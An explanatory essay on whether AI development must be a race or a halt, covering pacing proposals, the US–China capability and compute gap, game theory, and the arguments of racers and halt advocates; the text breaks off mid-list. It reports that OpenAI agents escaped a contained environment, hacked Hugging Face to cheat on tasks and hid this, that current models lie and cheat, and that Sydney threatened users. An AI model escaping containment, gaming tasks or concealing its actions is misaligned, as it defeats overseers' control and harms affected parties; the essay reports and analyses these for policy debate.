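# Arms race dynamics in AI development: whether racing or halting are the real options

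## What racing, halting and pacing mean in the AI debate

People who argue about how fast to develop artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from two options. Companies and governments can race, building more powerful systems as fast as they can because a rival might otherwise get there first, or they can halt, which means they stop making AI more powerful, either temporarily or permanently. During 2026 many leaders of the AI industry began to call for a middle option they named pacing, in which development continues at a deliberately limited speed. All three camps use a few terms from computer science, military history and game theory.

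### The technology and the danger

An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities through training, in which developers feed it very large amounts of data and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve its output. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, together with the work that makes them more capable. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in 2023, was at the frontier then and is far behind it now. Spam filters, route planners and most other everyday AI were never frontier systems, and proposals to slow or stop frontier AI generally do not cover them.

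Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. By 2030 a single frontier model might need millions. Governments can count and restrict chips far more easily than ideas or code, so the US export controls against China and many proposals for limiting AI focus on compute.

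Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody is known to have built it. One route that researchers take seriously is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does the next round of research faster.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written by Martin for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a small case from the summer of 2026. A group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They did this to cheat on their assigned tasks, and they concealed their actions. The larger fear is a similar failure in a system that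 nobody could switch off.

### Three kinds of rivalry

"AI race" can mean at least three things. One is an arms race, in which rivals build up their weapons in response to each other's stocks. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany each built more battleships because the other did. The relative size of their fleets mattered, and there was no fixed size at which either navy would have won the race.

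A race for a prize does have a finish line, and the first to arrive wins. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to put a person on the Moon, and the contest ended when the Americans landed in 1969. Ordinary competition is milder than either. Toyota and Volkswagen have competed for the same buyers for decades, both sell millions of cars a year, and a company that delays a new model by a few months loses some sales.

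The consequences of slowing down differ greatly among the three. A carmaker that slows loses revenue, while a runner who slows just before the tape may lose the whole prize. Two navies that slow together can end up as safe as before and richer. People who see AI as a race for a prize usually mean a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals lastingly, and they think superintelligence might provide one. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott doubts that AI has such a finish line. He argues that the space race had clear milestones, whereas AI development is continuous and an advantage from being first may soon fade.

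### A range of speeds

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible because a rival might reach the same capabilities first. By this definition, a company that works quickly only because its customers pay for better products is not racing. Halting means stopping the work that raises frontier capability, and a pause is a halt intended to be temporary. Neither requires switching off existing models.

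Pacing means continuing development at a deliberately limited speed so that safety work can keep up. It covers every speed between a halt and racing, which means developing AI as fast as money, chips and talent allow. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes one way to set the speed. Countries agree on an upper limit to the compute that anyone may use to train a model, and they can raise it in steps as conditions are met. A high enough limit has the same effect as no agreement, but even under a limit below what developers commonly use, AI still improves because better data and algorithms get more out of the same chips.

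A limit like this caps one input to progress and leaves the others unrestricted, so nobody sets the resulting speed directly. If algorithms improve faster than expected, so does AI. By the definition of pacing, the right speed also depends on how quickly safety work advances, though supporters do not always spell this out. If that work stalled, pacing could mean something close to a halt for a while.

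Martin points to a fatalism in the industry to explain why someone who thinks AI is dangerous might prefer slowing its development to pausing it. On this view, if the technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it, so an indefinite pause is impractical. People who hold it hope to slow development enough to get safeguards in place first. Someone who doesn't share this fatalism has less reason to choose a slowdown over a pause.

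### Two contests

AI companies race against one another, and so do countries. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI compete for customers, investors and researchers, but they all answer to the same government, which could in principle slow all of them at once. No higher authority could do that to the United States and China, which also compete for military power and political influence.

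The race among American AI companies is connected to the race with China. An American company under pressure to slow down can cite its American rivals as a reason not to, and if a law slowed them too, it could still cite China. But a person can take a different view of each race. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has called for pacing, and Anthropic has also urged policymakers to tighten controls on the compute that reaches Chinese labs so that democracies hold a commanding lead by 2028.

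The two countries may also have different goals. Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. He said they want to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services.

### How far China is behind

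Analysts measure the gap in capability between American and Chinese models in two ways, and the results sound contradictory. One way is to count how many months earlier American models reached the level of the best Chinese model. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. In its data, which run to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In the spring of 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. It used nine tests across five fields, two of which had unpublished questions that developers could not have trained on.

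Other analysts compare scores at a single date. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 9% in May and 6% in June, after a year in which the gap had averaged 10% to 15%. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%. These figures come from different analysts, who may have used different tests, so they do not show that the gap doubled between March and June.

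A lead of a few per cent and a lag of eight months can describe the same gap, since many months of progress may raise scores by only a few points on a test where all the best models already do well. The lag in months is more useful for the question of racing or halting because it roughly shows how long the United States could pause before China caught up.

The gap between Chinese and American models also varies by skill. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at programming the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. A week later British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which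 covered only hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages. The best American models turned about 20 of them into the most serious kind of attack, and Kimi K3 didn't manage this with any.

The most recent estimates put China further back. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned on November 27 of a lag of up to nine months. Two days later Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on AI, also put the American lead at nine months, up from three to six months. He linked the increase to new American curbs on three things Chinese developers had relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centres outside China, and the output of American models, which they used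 to train their own. These are press estimates and deserve less weight than the tests. The evidence as a whole suggests that in early December 2026 China's best public models were four to nine months behind overall.

The gap in compute is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to compare one of China's largest AI data centres, owned by the chip developer Huawei, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In November 2026 the Chinese site had roughly 7% of the American site's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, which implies more than a million for Colossus 2. These figures cover only two sites. Looking more broadly at chip production, Somala and Bye (2026), in *How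 far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. That ratio doesn't measure the gap between the two countries either, because Nvidia sells to much of the world and Chinese organizations have obtained some of its chips. Private investment in AI is also lopsided, at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), though these figures exclude state funds.

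### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice may depend on what others choose. For example, the owners of two neighboring bakeries must each decide whether to open on Sundays. The owners are the players, and a payoff is what a player gets from a given combination of choices, in this case income and free time. If both bakeries close, their customers buy bread on Saturday and both owners have a day off. If only one opens, it takes customers from the other. If both open, they share the same customers as before and neither owner has Sunday off.

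Suppose each owner values extra customers more than the day off. Opening then wins customers if the rival closes and avoids losing them if the rival opens. This makes opening a dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the other owner does. Both bakeries open, and the outcome is an equilibrium because neither owner can gain by changing course alone. Yet both owners would be happier if both closed. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

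Now suppose that the owners value a free Sunday more than extra customers, but not enough to give up the customers they already have. Each owner then does best by doing whatever the other does. Neither choice is dominant any longer, and there are two equilibria, one with both shops shut and one with both open. Which one results depends on what each owner expects the other to do. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether developers are in this situation or the previous one.

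### From the pause letter to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. Thousands of people signed, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but no leading lab stopped, and Musk launched xAI that same year. The US government took the opposite approach in July 2025 with *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. By Scott's account, the plan listed more than 90 federal measures with the express goal of winning. It also directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and assess the state of international competition. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help develop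 the means to slow automated AI research. In September Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. As Martin reads their position, none of the companies wanted to slow down without some assurance that the others would not take advantage.

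## The case for racing and the case for halting, premise by premise

Eight months before he called for pacing, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. Most arguments for racing start from this claim about rivals, while arguments for halting usually start from the claim that the technology is deadly no matter who builds it.

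### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an unusually full case for racing in June 2024. It appears in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Together with Amodei's January essay and the 2023 writings of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, it gives the following argument:

1. China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does.
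2. The first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage.
3. Losing to an authoritarian state would be about as bad as the disaster that supporters of a halt fear.
4. No agreement to stop could be verified and enforced well enough to hold.
5. So the United States and its allies must race.

Amodei reasoned that authoritarian governments would never give up powerful AI unless forced to, because it is worth so much and is simple to make with enough data and chips, and he saw no way to force them. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Chinese models were at best as good as those of second-tier American labs, but he expected an extraordinary effort once the Chinese Communist Party understood what was at stake. He argued that China could build power plants faster than the United States and could steal the key algorithms because security at American labs was so poor. He also thought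 China might have ample chips within a few years, which looks doubtful now that Huawei's output is still far behind Nvidia's. If Chan is right, Beijing hasn't made AGI its goal either. But neither point shows that China would stop if the United States did.

The case for a decisive advantage rests on an analogy with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a US-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year lead in technology destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year of lead would then equal more than ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would put a country as far ahead as the coalition was. He thinks the leader could even disable a rival's nuclear forces by locating its quietest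 submarines and sending swarms of tiny drones against its missiles. If progress were fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the analogy offers little support for the claim about nuclear forces.

Aschenbrenner argues that losing the race could let a dictator stay in power indefinitely. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them, but in his view a ruler with obedient robots in both roles would have no coup or uprising to fear. Andreessen shares the fear of China. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he described the Chinese Communist Party's development of AI as probably the scariest AI risk of all. He ended the essay, Fortune (2023) reported, by urging the West to drive its AI to "absolute global dominance". A month later, according to Fortune, he said that once China comes up in policy conversations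 in Washington, everyone suddenly agrees that American AI companies need to succeed.

The two men disagree about the danger of AI itself. Andreessen treats most fears about it as a moral panic, so he has little to weigh against the danger of losing the race. Aschenbrenner expects extreme safety risks, so he has to compare two disasters by how likely each is as well as how bad. Suppose, for illustration, that racing raises the chance of losing control of AI by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of a Chinese victory by 30. If both outcomes are equally bad, racing is the better choice, but it would be the worse one if the two figures were swapped. But a one-sided halt wouldn't remove the danger of losing control, because China's systems could escape control too.

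Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He worries less about whether inspectors would catch a country cheating than about how much it could gain from breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limits. The arms control treaties of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so neither could have come to dominate the other through a crash programme to build more. In a world without nuclear weapons, a country that secretly built a few would dominate everyone. He thinks a halt on AI would resemble the second case if a lead of only months is decisive. His objection to treaties therefore depends on his claim about decisive advantage, which is very uncertain. Someone who thinks a few months' lead would change little has much less reason to fear breakout.

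### The argument for halting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, argue for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on its companion website. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence built with anything like present methods would almost certainly escape human control and kill everyone.
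2. Safety research cannot catch up while development continues, at any speed.
3. A partial slowdown fails, because whoever carries on will still build superintelligence.
4. So everyone must stop.

The claim about control starts from how developers make AI. They train a model by adjusting up to trillions of internal numbers, and nobody can tell from these numbers why the model does what it does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2026) adds that current models lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. Developers can find such faults in a weak model and try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that early errors with superintelligence would leave no one alive to learn from them.

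Amodei thinks the prediction of inevitable disaster treats "a vague conceptual argument" about incentives as proof. The argument is that an AI trained on many kinds of tasks might learn that gaining power helps with all of them, and then seek power everywhere. He replies that real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text rather than pursuing one goal single-mindedly, and that theory has been a poor guide to how they behave. He still considers loss of control a real risk. Scher and colleagues cite his estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization. They also cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more.

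Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since governments take strict precautions against far smaller dangers. But a lower risk makes it harder to get every country to join. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no informed government would defect, because building superintelligence would be suicide. They concede that if AI had a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, some state might be reckless enough to try. So if Amodei's numbers are right, a ban could still be justified, but there is much less reason to expect every country to keep to it willingly.

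Both sides agree that current models give safety researchers plenty to study. Yudkowsky and Soares write that existing models show enough unexplained behaviour to occupy researchers for decades. They mention Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, which threatened users for reasons nobody has fully explained. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September 2026 essay, Amodei calls current models an almost endless gold mine for research into alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to be worth studying for this purpose. The two sides disagree about how long the work would take. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the whole present approach to AI a dead end for alignment and want researchers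 to find another.

Even if alignment takes decades, it doesn't follow that people should stop working on it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports a major effort to restrain AI capabilities but objects to advocates who would all but abandon technical safety work. It argues that safety research is worth doing even for someone who expects alignment to be difficult.

The argument that a partial slowdown would fail is mostly that some developers would be left out. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the delay would probably last a couple of years. Halting only training wouldn't be enough either, because algorithms would keep improving. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to ban research too, in case further breakthroughs make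 superintelligence so easy to build that nobody could prevent it.

They accept that governments might have to use military force against a country that insisted on continuing, and they cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. They don't expect the ban to last forever, but think eighty years might be enough. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a global pause is unlikely and that the worldwide powers needed to enforce one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. Racers fear the same outcome from a Chinese victory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own plan carries some risk of authoritarianism, but consider it smaller than the risk on the current path.

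### All or nothing

Both arguments depend on all-or-nothing premises. In the racing argument, China either stops or doesn't, a lead is decisive, and an agreement that isn't fully secure is worthless. In the halting argument, people either know how to control superintelligence or they die, and a restriction that isn't worldwide only changes who builds it.

In much of the public debate, the two sides are also arguing about different proposals. The blogger Scott Alexander satirized this in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026), an invented dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing that the United States and China both pause, and the other keeps answering that a unilateral pause would hand victory to China. Alexander says almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and he quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which asks for a treaty that includes China. Both speakers could be right, because racing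 may well be better than stopping alone but worse than stopping together. China's likely response to a unilateral pause is weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer of a mutual one.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes how people who feared extinction from AI also long ignored the middle ground of actively slowing it down. They spent about 15 years trying to design a safe superintelligence before many of them considered stopping others from building a dangerous one.

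### Four questions inside "race or halt"

The choice between racing and halting combines at least four separate questions, and a person can answer each one differently.

**Who is bound?** A limit can apply to one company, to every company in a country, or to the whole world.

**How fast may development go?** A limit can stop development altogether or barely slow it.

A limit on AI development could cover training new models, using AI to do AI research, or releasing models to the public. A rule that only delays releases would keep a dangerous model from customers, but the developer could still use it internally to build a stronger one.

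**Does the limit depend on conditions?** A six-month pause ends on a fixed date, whatever researchers have learned by then, but other limits start or end when a specified condition is met. The pause supporter in Alexander's dialogue suggests that the United States and China prepare the means to pause, agree on a danger sign that would trigger a pause, and agree on what they would need to see before resuming. Malo Bourgon of MIRI described the preparation in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca. He wants governments to build the technical, legal and institutional ability to stop, which he calls an "off-switch", so that they have the option.

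Three proposals from 2026 give quite different answers. Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty. Amodei proposed a plan for pacing, which he extended in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presented its proposal in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

| | Scher and colleagues | Amodei | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
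| Who is bound | All countries, led by the United States and China | Anthropic first, then companies in democracies, then other countries as far as possible | The United States first, then China and others by agreement |
| Speed | No further progress towards superintelligence | Slower than now, without a halt | A pause, then a slowdown under a deal; without a deal, as slow as possible without losing to China |
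| Activities | Large training runs and research that raises capability | Mainly the use of new models to build better ones, plus training and release of models that pose an unacceptable risk | AI research and development |
| Conditions | Lasts until people can build superintelligence safely, perhaps decades | A waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend | Depends on China's response and on high confidence in safety |

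Lifland's plan begins with a halt by one country and turns into cautious competition if China refuses to cooperate, so neither "race" nor "halt" describes it well. Scher and colleagues come closest to proposing a pure halt, but even their treaty has a condition for ending it.

Someone also has to judge whether a company or country has met a condition. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving this to the industry and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. But Amodei's plan would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and he wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. Lifland supports both ideas but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of measuring these risks is still so poor.

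### Is it a false choice?

Amodei rejects both racing and halting. He thinks refusing to build AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast is reckless. Supporters of a halt reply, with good reason, that building it more slowly would still end in disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a wait-and-see policy because nobody knows at what level of capability AI becomes uncontrollable. Scher made the same point in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), arguing for stopping soon instead of trying to get close to that level.

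The proposed limits may also be very weak. Lifland estimated the effect of Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. The median estimate was that it would delay AI that could fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that such a rule would slow development by far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

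This objection is strong against a speed limit that ignores how safety work is going, but weaker against one that tightens when safety work stalls. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely, so the disagreement is about whether anyone would recognize the danger in time. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that careful engineering solves most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks even Anthropic's best practice is woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

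Racers reply that every slowdown eventually becomes one-sided, because the United States can restrain its own companies but a rival that promised to do the same would have a strong incentive to cheat. Better understanding of the danger might not help. Aschenbrenner argues that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could leave them behind permanently.

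That reply works better against a long halt than a short delay. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years so that the United States can use part of it for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical moment. In January, Amodei similarly wanted to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment, and use the time gained to build AI more carefully. So both men accept that a country can slow down alone, within the limits of its lead. Amodei had changed his mind by September because of the danger of AI, after progress sped up over the summer and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He hadn't become more optimistic about China's willingness to stop.

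The American lead of four to nine months is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answers that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, such as tighter chip controls. Slowing frontier development in the United States might also slow China somewhat, because Chinese developers have trained their models on the output of American ones. Lifland is unconvinced because he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China.

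Aschenbrenner also wants a deal with China eventually. He would offer it once the United States was clearly going to win and China had no better option than to accept. The pause supporter in Alexander's dialogue would offer it now, reasoning that China already has more to gain from a pause because it is behind. Waiting for a larger lead might improve the terms, but Aschenbrenner himself points out that a country about to lose for good may try to sabotage or attack its rival's AI projects while it still can.

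## Is AI development an arms race?

Advocates of racing usually describe AI development as a contest that somebody will win, with China as the main opponent. This description could be wrong in several ways. If AI has no finish line, a lead of a few months isn't worth a large risk. If China is aiming at something else, the United States may be racing mainly against itself. And if talk of a race makes a rival speed up, the description may come true only because people acted on it.

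### Is there a finish line?

A decisive advantage would be the nearest thing to a finish line in an AI race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) set out two conditions for such an advantage. Superintelligence would have to increase military power too suddenly for rivals to respond, and it would have to defeat their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the increase were gradual, other countries could build their own systems and roughly keep up.

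Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of a few months might be decisive depends on how fast AI improves. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a developer with a seven-month lead is about 1.5 times as capable as its follower by that measure. If it doubles every month, the same lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as capable. The case for a decisive advantage therefore depends less on today's gap than on whether recursive self-improvement will speed up progress a great deal.

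In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) conclude that if the leader's AI began to improve itself, rivals would soon catch up once their own systems did the same. They point out that most technologies run into diminishing returns, and they expect shortages of hardware, factories and electricity to limit self-improving AI as well. But their conclusion follows only if the leader's progress slows down. If it keeps accelerating, a follower on the same path falls further behind in capability even though the lag in months stays the same.

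Even a very large lead in AI capability might not overcome an opponent's nuclear weapons. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that nuclear security specialists have a hard time accepting that it would. The political scientist James Fearon likewise expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it gained no lasting dominance over the Soviet Union. Supporters of racing can answer that the early American arsenal was small and that superintelligence might be far more powerful, but nobody can test either side's prediction in advance.

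Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that where a technology first appears often matters less than where it spreads most widely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he notes that Germany led in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economy. He attributes this to the large number of American engineers who could put new machinery to use in many industries. Japan led in important parts of electronics in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely. Ding and Allan Dafoe found a similar pattern in armed forces, which electricity changed broadly but slowly. If AI resembles electricity, a country months behind the frontier but better at using AI in its factories and hospitals could gain more than the country at the frontier.

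Ding's account is a good guide to AI as a tool that people must learn to use, but a much less certain guide to superintelligence. People took decades to reorganize factories around electric motors, while a sufficiently capable AI might do much of the work of reorganizing workplaces around itself. None of Ding's cases involves a technology that does scientific research.

Leads also shrink because rivals copy the leader. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. It kept the method secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson also cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than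 16 million exchanges with its models. The models' answers can be used to train other models. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader that speeds up may speed up its rivals too.

Some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those technologies depend on expensive factories and on skills that can't be acquired by downloading files. Frontier AI is only partly like them, because its algorithms leak easily but the chips it runs on are much harder to copy. This may be why Chinese developers have stayed close to the American frontier since 2023 without reaching it.

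### What is China trying to do?

The best-known sceptic is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he examined the claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. He concluded that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

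He and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, summarized the evidence in The Wire China in 2025. Like Chan, they found that China's leaders cared more about spreading AI through the economy, which is the purpose of the AI+ policy, than about AGI. Most of the country's influential policy advisers didn't think AGI was imminent. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large state project to build AGI, like the Manhattan Project.

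Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, adds that the AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Chinese government also hasn't tried to gather the country's compute in one place, which a serious state programme would need. Chinese companies have also spent much less than American ones. The developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

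Several developments in 2026 point the other way. In March, China's new Five-Year Plan promised to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer considers this wording cautious and non-committal, but ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* makes a good case for taking it more seriously. The Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, but the plan lists it separately from general-purpose large models, so the second translation doesn't fit well.

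The laboratories have been more explicit. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and a step towards superintelligence (ChinaTalk, 2025). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a private meeting in May 2026 that AGI was the company's only main line of work. Li and Wen (2026) obtained a leaked transcript of the meeting for *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, and an investor in the company confirmed it was genuine. Liang expected developers to solve continual learning after agents, and then to reach recursive self-improvement, where a model could develop its own next version. Other Chinese companies are also interested in recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*.

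The state has also put some money into this effort. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7 billion, in its first round of outside funding. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (Lin, 2026) lists the national AI industry fund among the investors, although Liang contributed the most, about 20 billion yuan.

Someone can want AGI without racing for it. Liang told the investors that his staff seldom work overtime because research needs a relaxed atmosphere, and that he was in no hurry to make money from products. Yet he hoped to cut the gap with the United States to six or even three months, using a fraction of the compute. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies are more focused on AGI than most people believe. He said they see themselves as fast followers who can benefit from American work on alignment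 and security. A fast follower might slow down if the leader did, because it would have less to copy, but it might also use the opportunity to overtake it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion therefore still fits the Chinese government reasonably well, but no longer fits China's leading laboratories. The government's published plans might omit a secret project, just as American budgets concealed the atomic bomb during the Second World War. But a project on the scale of the largest American data centres would be hard to hide from satellites, and the known Chinese sites are far smaller.

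American policy isn't entirely consistent with a race to AGI either. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. As President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, a goal that calls for selling more chips abroad.

Chinese officials and state media describe the contest as an American attempt to hold China back. Amodei's September essay asked for China's cooperation on pacing but also for continued limits on its access to chips. The state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman criticized "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Two days later in the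 Global Times, Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought that American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down, since each wanted only the others to.

State media articles are partly propaganda, so they are weak evidence of what China's leaders privately believe. The complaint still has some substance. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the compute it needs. A Chinese official who fears falling permanently behind has reason to distrust a slowdown that preserves the American lead.

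Some Chinese commentators also sound much like Americans who favor racing. *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026) reported a Chinese academic's warning that China must reform how it innovates or lose power, perhaps including leverage over Taiwan. Others worry more about the technology itself. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it didn't call for a slowdown.

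### Can talk of a race start one?

A security dilemma arises when the steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second country responds with similar steps, the first takes these as proof that it was right to worry, and both end up less secure. This can happen even if neither wants to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending, and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

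Defensive uses of AI are hard to distinguish from offensive ones. A model that finds flaws in a country's own networks for engineers to repair can also find flaws in a rival's. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could disagree about which is ahead even with the same evidence. Experts disagree about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders overall.

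Arbel and Tokson think talk of a race can create a security dilemma where none existed. When American leaders announce that they are racing for dominance, Chinese leaders have a reason to invest more, which seems to confirm the American fear. The China specialist Samm Sacks saw a small example in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the US government published its plan for winning the AI race. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

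According to Transformer, American technology companies have promoted the race story since about 2017, often when they wanted something from the government:

- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
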